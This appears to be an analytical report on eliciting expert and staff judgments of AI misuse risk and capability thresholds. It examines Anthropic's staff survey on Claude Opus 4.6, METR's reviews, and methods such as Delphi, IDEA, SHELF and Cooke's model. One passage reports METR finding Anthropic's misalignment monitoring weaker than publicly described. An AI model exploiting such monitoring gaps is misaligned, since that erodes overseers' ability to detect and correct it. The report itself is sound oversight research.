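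Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show a company how much risk its model's skill adds. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a conditional forecast can reflect the causes of the condition as well as its effects. If a model matched virologists by early 2026, experts who had expected this years later would conclude that AI in general was advancing much faster than they had thought. Their 1.5% forecast would then include the other dangers of faster AI progress, such as better tools for designing experiments. It would not follow that virology skill alone adds 1.2 percentage points, or that a company could remove them by making its model worse at virology.

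Newer estimates have the same problem. In May and June 2026, the AI panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the probability that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert's figure for 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Only one of the two scenarios will happen, so nobody can ever directly check the difference between them. Alexander reports that the institute's researchers are using a computer strategy game to study how well AI forecasters answer such conditional questions, because players can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. The AI systems they tested about a year earlier were much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

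### Who is on the panel

The institute recruited the experts for its first study from the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity. They were well qualified, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. But people who attend workshops on a danger probably take it more seriously than colleagues who don't, and those who agree to a long survey about it may take it even more seriously.

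Such self-selection can greatly change a median. Suppose that 55 of 100 specialists think a yearly risk is 0.1% and 45 think it is 1%, so the median is 0.1%. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second join a panel, it will have 22 people who say 0.1% and 27 who say 1%. The median is now 1%, though nobody has changed their mind. The mean rises only from about 0.5% to 0.6%. Selection can also lower the estimates, for example if an organiser recruits mostly biologists whose own research would suffer under new restrictions.

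Superforecasters were selected differently, mostly for their record on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is often a good strategy. The table compares their forecasts with specialists' on four questions, three from the 2022 tournament and one from the Active Site study.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches Olympiad gold level by 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance | It did |
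| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |
| Novices with models who finish the core tasks | 16% | 40% (virologists) | 5.2% |

In every row, the specialists expected more to happen. This made them more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about climate technology and novices in a laboratory. That may be why neither group did better overall in the tournament. The tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that is not statistically significant. DellaVigna and Vivalt similarly found that expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate, and that people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

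Individual participants in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, including some about biological and nuclear weapons. The no-change rule does well on such questions almost automatically, and would keep doing well until an attack happened, so a good score on them is poor evidence that someone can estimate how likely an attack is. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on knew that generalists can sometimes compete with specialists, but they left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate a model's uplift for one step of a cyberattack.

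Specialists and generalists disagree most about the largest risks. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that, beyond the tournament's estimates of human extinction, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than the biorisk experts did. The organisers recruited some of these experts because they study existential and catastrophic risks, so the group doesn't represent everyone who works on biological risk. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views.

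Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when they run little risk of being embarrassed by what happens. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were about the long term. The less worried participants may have been equally safe from embarrassment, since their forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon either.

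In the tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy didn't show whose long-term estimates to believe. The result was similar in the second biorisk study, where the 15 people who best predicted the trial put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. That difference is small next to the 200-fold range within the panel.

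Specialists' tendency to worry more than generalists may be fading, at least on AI. In the institute's AI panel, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts did between mid-2025 and spring 2026. They now give a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from experts. A company that adds superforecasters to its panel to offset experts' higher estimates can no longer count on getting lower ones.

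Very few forecasts of misuse have been scored, but the AI panel has made some that will be. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2028, the figures are $35 billion and $50 billion. Reported losses are only part of the damage, and AI is only one influence on them. Still, they will be better evidence of how well experts judge misuse than another test score would be, because they measure harm that people actually suffered.

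## Can a company's staff judge whether their own model has crossed a threshold?

The people who know a new AI model best usually work for the company that built it. They use it before outsiders can, but they also have a stake in whether it crosses a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on its own staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated research. At the time, a model crossed that threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

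### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's automated tests could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set of research tasks. On a second set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence only if a model scored below 0.6. The designer of the tests had chosen that cutoff by judgment. On a task about making code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

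The cut-offs also gave inconsistent results. Opus 4.6 exceeded several of the cut-offs for the harder threshold but fell short of the one for an easier threshold, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic tested for this ability with 45 software problems, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of them on average, slightly below the 22.5 it needed.

Anthropic decided that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence that the model was below the threshold. This is reasonable, because a model that fails short, well-defined tasks can't do a researcher's job, but one that passes them may still be unable to manage a week of vaguely specified work. Without those tests, the decision about the threshold rested "primarily" on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to the model's system card.

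Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that improvements to a model's tools and supporting software would, within three months, make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher. It included people who were not heavy users of the model, because the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

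Anthropic said it contacted the five because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with a yes, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. It reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold. It expected only that a model above the threshold would receive "many affirmative responses" from most or all parts of the company, so there is no way to tell whether five yes answers out of 16 would have been enough.

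### METR's objections

METR examined the survey in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had shown METR the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, which the public has not seen.

The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the probability at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. Sixteen such answers would be consistent with an average belief anywhere from zero to almost 50%, yet Anthropic was using them to support a risk rating of "very low". METR considered this a significant problem and recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage. Slight pressure could also change the result, because with a single cut-off, someone who moves from 55% to 45% changes their answer from yes to no.

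METR had smaller concerns about the survey's wording. The title mentioned "ASL 4", the next level of safeguards, and staff read in the first line that the company would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The key question appeared under a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that this wording led staff to understate the model's abilities. Nobody has tested whether it did, for instance by giving some staff a neutral version.

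METR also worried that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of what they said.

Following up only with people who gave one of the answers can distort a survey's result, even without any pressure. Suppose that 100 people take a similar survey and 30 of them would say yes after careful thought. If a fifth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer, 24 of the 30 say yes and so do 14 of the other 70, for a total of 38. Organisers who question only the people who said yes will correct those 14 mistakes but miss the 6 people who said no by mistake, so they will report 24 instead of the 30 they would have found by questioning everyone.

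One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In its original review, METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the probability below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

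METR also questioned whether a unanimous "no" would have been enough. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the research direction, AI progress could accelerate enormously even though the models had not replaced the researchers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. If METR had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

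By the time the review appeared, the three months in the survey question had passed, and nothing had happened to suggest that the 11 people who first said no were wrong. The follow-up may well have made the count more accurate. But this is weak support for the method, because sixteen people who all put the probability at 1% would have given the same answers, and looked just as right, as sixteen who all put it at 45%.

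### Judging AI's effect on one's own work

METR doubted that staff could give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Its main evidence was its 2025 trial, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI but still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would have spent about 119 minutes but thought they had spent 80, which is off by a factor of about 1.5.

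Staff in Anthropic's survey estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. If they misjudged their time by the same factor as the developers, the actual median gain was about 34%. This is only an illustration, since the staff used a newer model than the developers did, and for different work.

The developers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff did the same, they would have been too ready to say that the model could replace a colleague, which would make their "no" answers more reassuring. The wording and the follow-up may have pushed the result the other way. The trial gives good reason to doubt the staff's accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that they underestimated the model.

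The survey question was also harder than the one the developers got wrong. The developers had to judge work they had just finished, while the staff had to predict what three months of better tools could do for a model that some of them had barely used. Better tools can have a large effect. On the code-optimisation task, a new software setup more than doubled the model's performance.

METR considers the data from its follow-up trial unreliable, so there is no equally good measurement for the models of late 2026. The closest substitute is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. In informal polls on the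 company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence and that they measure something different.

Twelvefold and twofold could both be right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers would have to work for overall progress to double:

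1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, the algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so the work has to increase by a factor of about 4 to 9.
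3. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, which raises the factor to perhaps 10.

This is surprisingly close to what the staff reported. But the second step squares the figure from the first, so the result is very sensitive to that figure. If algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast as before, the work would have to increase by a factor of little more than 2. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calls the estimate very uncertain. Together, the estimate and the 2025 trial suggest that a company can't correct its staff's answers by dividing them by a fixed number.

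### Motives to go low and motives to go high

Counting a missing answer as a "no" made the survey results look more reassuring than they were, and the answer scale, the wording and the one-sided follow-up may have done the same. Motivational bias is a plausible explanation. A company earns less if it has to delay a model, and its employees may own shares in it. Loyalty can also bias employees, even if they aren't thinking about money, because people tend to give colleagues they trust the benefit of the doubt.

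In this case, though, a yes would have required little extra from Anthropic. The threshold called for security measures that the company already applied to Opus 4.6 and a written argument about the risks of misalignment, which it published anyway. Anthropic also disclosed the five inconvenient answers in its system card, when it could easily have left them out. The later risk report gave only the result after the follow-up. That is a serious omission, but it looks more like careless summarising than concealment. Staff who saw "ASL 4" in the survey's title may still have thought the stakes were much higher.

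Other motives can raise estimates. Some people join AI companies because they fear a catastrophe, and they may prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. An organisation that raises money to study a risk has a reason to find it serious, and a specialist who has warned about it for years may not want to call the latest model harmless.

A company can benefit from high estimates too. In its US filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Such a warning gives the company some protection if investors later complain that it hid a risk. Investors can also take it as a sign that the company's research is moving very fast.

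Researchers have not measured how much any of these motives changes threshold judgments. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey expected companies to underestimate risks, but this was an opinion. METR's review identified features of Anthropic's survey that may have favoured a particular answer, but it does not show why the survey had them.

A company could test for part of this bias by giving half its staff a survey that mentions the threshold and the other half one that doesn't. It would need far more than 16 people. If 31% say yes to the neutral version, as in Anthropic's first count, and mentioning the threshold lowers this to 15%, the company would need about 105 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

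Outsiders sometimes give lower estimates than insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more. The company's staff had seen evidence that the outsiders had not, and this probably affected the estimates more than anyone's motives did.

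### Reviewers from outside

Outside reviewers don't share the staff's loyalty to the company, but they depend on the company for evidence, and it may control what they publish. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk judgments several times in 2026. The table compares three of those reviews.

| METR's review | Its verdict | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate | Veto and redaction | Used neither |
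| October, misalignment | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Veto and redaction | Used neither |
| November, automated research | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold | Redaction of non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company that can veto reviews could allow only favourable ones to be published. In the May review, Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published.

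For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the published report, so even a lightweight review with access to internal material can be useful.

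The November review concerned a judgment very close to the threshold. Anthropic had adopted that threshold in July, and it would be crossed if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. In its public August report, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, and although the company thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

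Given so much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost meaningless, but the company's public wording placed its models below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has now crossed it.

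METR had far more access for this work than for the October review. It saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but did not use the unreleased models itself. Most of what it learned was commercially sensitive, and Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that important evidence was missing and describe some of it in general terms, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Giving reviewers more access can therefore improve their conclusions while making those conclusions harder for others to check.

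Reviews also tend to come late. METR's May review appeared about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and its November review came almost four months after the date it covered. Reviewers who work inside the company could give their opinion before a decision. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the METR staff also received company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

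Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

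Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whose power comes from the law rather than from the bank. But METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and disputed its judgment about a threshold, so the reviews are more than a formality. In all three of these reviews, METR accepted that the risk was low, so they don't show how either side would respond if METR concluded that it was high.

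A reviewer whom the company's management did not choose would be more independent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators or their advisers could then read the evidence that the company removed from METR's assessment and judge whether it supports METR's conclusions.

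## How much bias can structured elicitation methods remove?

Anthropic's survey of its staff would have been more convincing if the company had decided beforehand whom to question again and how many yes answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold. In structured elicitation, organisers make such decisions before anyone answers. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes five established procedures, including the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol, the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF) and Cooke's classical model. The report, written for health economists, does not rank the five by accuracy.

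### Delphi: anonymous answers in rounds

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It usually goes like this:

1. Each expert receives the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with reasons.
2. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and arguments.
3. The experts privately revise their answers.
4. The facilitator repeats this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.

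Because nobody knows who said what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor, and the professor can back down without embarrassment. The written reasons also expose misread questions. But the summary shows everyone where the middle of the group lies, and some people will move towards it without having learned anything. Agreement in the third round is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first. Soares and colleagues note that organisers have defined "consensus" as anything from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority avoids having to define consensus by running a fixed number of rounds and then averaging the final answers.

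In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used structured elicitation to question 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On average, they gave a 21% probability that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years, or 12% if companies and governments took pragmatic measures.

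The 21% is not the probability of an attack that kills a million people, because an expert could expect AI-assisted crime to pass $100 billion without expecting any deaths. Cybercrime already costs an estimated $500 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one type of harm. They also warn that their panel had no record as forecasters and that the experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. Anonymous rounds don't correct for another problem they raise, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

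Two details of the procedure may have discouraged experts from changing their answers or influenced how they changed them. To save time, the organisers prefilled later rounds with each expert's earlier answers, so anyone who did nothing kept their old number. Experts also saw each other's comments alongside AI-written summaries of them. The effect of either detail is unknown, and because the survey had no questions with known answers, nobody can tell whether the third round was more accurate than the first.

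Delphi is also slow. Lorenz and Fritz cite an estimate of three to four months for three rounds, by which time a company may have released another model.

### IDEA: ask for the extremes first

The IDEA protocol adds a discussion to Delphi. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain that experts first investigate the question and answer privately. They then see how their answers compare with the others', discuss the differences with a facilitator's help, and privately answer again. The organisers combine the final answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

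For a quantity, such as the number of attempted attacks a year, each expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes experts think of reasons the value could be very low or very high before they have a best guess to anchor on. Experiments on whether a best guess narrows people's ranges have had conflicting results, but Hemming and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which the four questions reduced overconfidence. For the probability of a single event, they drop the fourth question because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability.

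The organisers have to use the fourth answer, the expert's confidence in their range, to rescale the ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 3 attempts a year, and they are 50% confident that the truth lies between 1 and 20. The organisers want a 90% range. If they stretch each side in proportion (by 90 ÷ 50, or 1.8), they get −0.6 to 34 attempts, and the lower limit is impossible. If they stretch on a logarithmic scale, they get 0.4 to 91, which nearly triples the upper limit. The expert may never learn which method they used. Hemming and colleagues say that organisers should document such assumptions and explain them to the experts, and that there is not yet a standard method for turning the answers into a full probability distribution.

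The protocol has done fairly well in tests. Its developers refined it in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community that began in 2011. Adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi process made answers more accurate, and past performance on similar questions helped identify the most valuable experts. The questions were mostly geopolitical, and their answers could be checked later.

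Murray and colleagues chose the IDEA protocol for their AI risk models, but the two groups that used it in SaferAI's pilot still ended with average uplifts of 47 and 13 percentage points. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background information until after the first estimates because experts may anchor on it, but SaferAI's experts saw the 25% baseline before they gave any answer.

### SHELF: one distribution for the whole group

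In SHELF, a trained facilitator helps each expert separately to express their beliefs as a probability distribution. The experts then meet, see one another's distributions and discuss why they differ. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Software draws the resulting curve so that the group can check and change it.

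Imagining what an outside observer would believe lets experts accept a shared answer without giving up their own. A biologist who believes the risk is 1% can agree that an outsider who had listened to both sides would give some probability to the risk being 0.01%. A good facilitator can also notice when someone has misunderstood a question or is giving a suspiciously narrow range, which an online form can't do.

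But SHELF brings back the social pressure that Delphi tries to remove, because the experts know who disagrees with them. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, warn that group interaction methods can fail to overcome troublesome group dynamics. The facilitator also has a lot of influence, so if a company's employee runs the meeting and describes what the impartial observer would think, the organiser's motives can bias the result even when every expert is independent. An outside facilitator and a record of each expert's individual distribution would reduce this risk.

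SHELF exercises don't normally test experts on questions with known answers. A company that uses SHELF learns what the experts could agree on, but gets no evidence of how accurate their agreed judgments are.

### Cooke's classical model: test the experts first

The mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a different approach in 1988, testing the experts and giving more weight to those who do well. The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers do or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three values, or quantiles, that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

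These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in the bins in the proportions 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. To measure how far the actual proportions are from these, the organisers calculate

T = 2N × [sum over the four bins of s × ln(s ÷ p)]

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the proportion of true answers that fell in a bin, and p is the proportion that should have. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

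Suppose the true answers to ten seed questions fall in an expert's four bins 2, 3, 3 and 2 times. The outer bins each add 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.05), or 0.277, and the inner bins each add 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.45), or −0.122. The four terms sum to 0.311, so T is 6.22 and the score is about 0.10. For an expert whose counts are 1, 4, 5 and 0, T is 1.50 and the score is about 0.68.

An expert whose 90% ranges contain all ten answers, split evenly around the medians, scores 0.55. The score is below 0.68 because one answer in ten should fall outside a 90% range, so having none outside suggests that the ranges are too wide.

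A ten-question test can fail to detect overconfidence. Researchers often treat a score below 0.05 as a sign of poor calibration, so the overconfident expert who scored 0.10 would pass. Yet this expert missed four of the ten answers, and Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1% of the time. The score is more lenient because it compares all four bins at once, and this expert's answers are perfectly balanced around the median. The chi-squared formula is also an approximation that works best with many questions.

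The score also doesn't reflect the direction of an error. An expert with bins of 0, 2, 6 and 2 set the median too low on eight questions out of ten, and one with bins of 2, 6, 2 and 0 set it too high on eight. Both score about 0.12, but the first may be far more dangerous to rely on for a safety threshold, so organisers should look at the bins as well as the score.

### From scores to weights

An expert could be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful, so the classical model also has an information score. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains all the experts' values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. They then calculate how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over that interval:

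information = sum over the four bins of p × ln(p ÷ r)

Here r is the bin's share of the interval. The organisers average this over all questions, multiply it by the calibration score and scale the products so the weights add up to 100%. The table shows three invented experts whose 90% ranges always cover the middle 60%, 30% or 20% of the interval.

| Expert | Answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
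|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, widest ranges | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 62% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 32% |
| C, narrowest ranges | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 | 1.15 | 0.016 | 6% |

Expert C's ranges contain the truth half the time, which is typical of people in experiments on overconfidence. They are also the most informative, but this can't make up for their poor calibration. In real studies, information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

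The organisers can also set a cut-off and give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below it. In the standard version, they choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves most of the panel with no weight. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to a few billionths, and only two experts received any weight. The equally weighted combination of all nine scored 0.044, and the combination of those two scored 0.93.

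### Does weighting by performance work?

In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, only 87 of about 320 experts passed the calibration test by scoring above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. Equally weighted combinations of the experts' distributions did much better than the typical expert, and the lowest of them scored 0.04. When experts give narrow ranges in different places, averaging their distributions produces a wide one, which partly corrects their overconfidence. A company can therefore remove some of this bias by averaging its experts' distributions, without testing the experts.

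Performance weighting usually does better still. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and a colleague found that it beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 earlier studies, and beat both equal weighting and the single best expert in 27. The paper notes that the comparison may have favoured performance weighting because it scored the methods by calibration times information, the same product that sets the weights. The comparison also used the same seed questions to choose the weights and to test them.

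A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and checks the result on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 31 of the 33 newer studies on the questions used to set the weights, and in 26 on the questions held back. If the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins would happen less than once in 1,000 tries, so the advantage is probably real. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the medians of performance-weighted combinations reduced prediction error by 43%, compared with 29% for equal weights, which left about a fifth less error. Cooke took part in most of this research and has an interest in his own method.

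The questions held back for testing were also seed questions. Researchers later observed the quantities the experts had been recruited to estimate in only two of the 45 earlier studies and none of the 33 newer ones. The evidence shows that skill on some seed questions carries over to similar ones, but gives little indication of whether it carries over to the quantities the experts were recruited to estimate.

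The cut-off may make performance weighting less accurate. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts and tested their combined answers on new questions. Without a cut-off, performance weighting reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the standard cut-off, which put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, there was little or no improvement. These are simulations, but they suggest that a company should hesitate to ignore seven out of nine experts based on their answers to 13 questions.

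Critics also object that experts can game the calibration score. Under a good scoring rule, people get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs. Colson and Cooke reply that the calibration score meets this standard when there are many questions. With only ten questions, an expert who had given ranges wide enough to contain every answer could raise their score from 0.55 to 0.68 by deliberately missing one.

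The choice of questions also affects some experts more than others. Suppose all ten seed questions are about AI models' scores on different tests, and a breakthrough then raises all the scores. Every expert who did not foresee the breakthrough will guess too low on most of the ten questions, even though they failed to predict only one event. In Calleo's simulations, when seed questions were strongly related, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, instead of the intended 5%.

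### Biases that weighting cannot reach

The classical model weights the experts' answers but doesn't correct them, so if every best guess is too low, any weighted average of them will be too low as well. Delphi and IDEA can do a little more, because an expert might offer an argument that changes everyone's mind, but they can't help if nobody on the panel has thought of that argument.

Seed questions are also a poor defence against motivational bias, because an expert who judges uncertainty well on them may not do so when money is involved. An employee has no stake in the number of fish caught in a lake or the result of a public test, so they can answer such questions honestly and earn a large weight. They can then skew the estimate that decides whether the company releases its model.

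Experts' opinions of one another seem to be a poor substitute for testing them. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them did no better.

### The combining rule can decide the outcome

Suppose three experts estimate the yearly risk that a model adds at 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, and that a successful attack would kill 50,000 people.

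| Rule | Combined estimate | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.435% | 218 |
| Median | 0.3% | 150 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.11% | 57 |

The model passes only under the geometric mean if the company's limit is 0.2%, and fails only under the mean if the limit is 0.4%. Weighting the experts by performance could also change the result. With the weights of experts A, B and C above, the combined estimate is about 0.16% if A gave the lowest figure and C the highest, and about 0.7% if A gave the highest and C the lowest.

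The mean is the natural choice for a limit on expected harm, provided that any of the three experts could be right, but a single very high answer can raise it a lot. The geometric mean suits experts who tend to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but a single very low answer can pull it down. If the first expert had said 0.00005% instead of 0.005%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 0.11% to 0.025%, while the mean would have hardly changed. Extreme answers on either side have little effect on the median, even when they come from a lone expert who knows something the others don't.

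For a decision about catastrophic harm, the mean seems the best default, because the other two rules can hide a small chance of a very large loss. The company should commit to its rule in advance and also report the results the other two would have given.

The way experts' ranges are combined also matters. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0.01% to 0.1% and another's is 1% to 10%. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives a range of about 0.5% to 5%, which excludes everything the first expert thought likely. Averaging the two distributions gives roughly 0.01% to 8% (if both are lognormal), which shows how much the experts disagree. Averaging the ends of the ranges produced a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies.

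### What could serve as seed questions for AI misuse?

Good seed questions come from the experts' own field. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than anyone else, and their answers don't predict how well they judge their own subject. For the seed questions in the Great Lakes study, experts estimated figures for fish catches and sport-fishing spending that the government had not yet published. Several kinds of question could serve as seed questions for AI misuse.

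| Seed question | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models' scores on a security test next quarter | Judgment of what models can do | All the answers depend on the pace of AI progress |
| Share of novices who complete each task in an unpublished trial | Judgment of uplift | There are few trials, and results within a trial are related |
| Hours that outside testers need to get past a model's safeguards | Judgment of safeguards | Testers may be more or less persistent than attackers |
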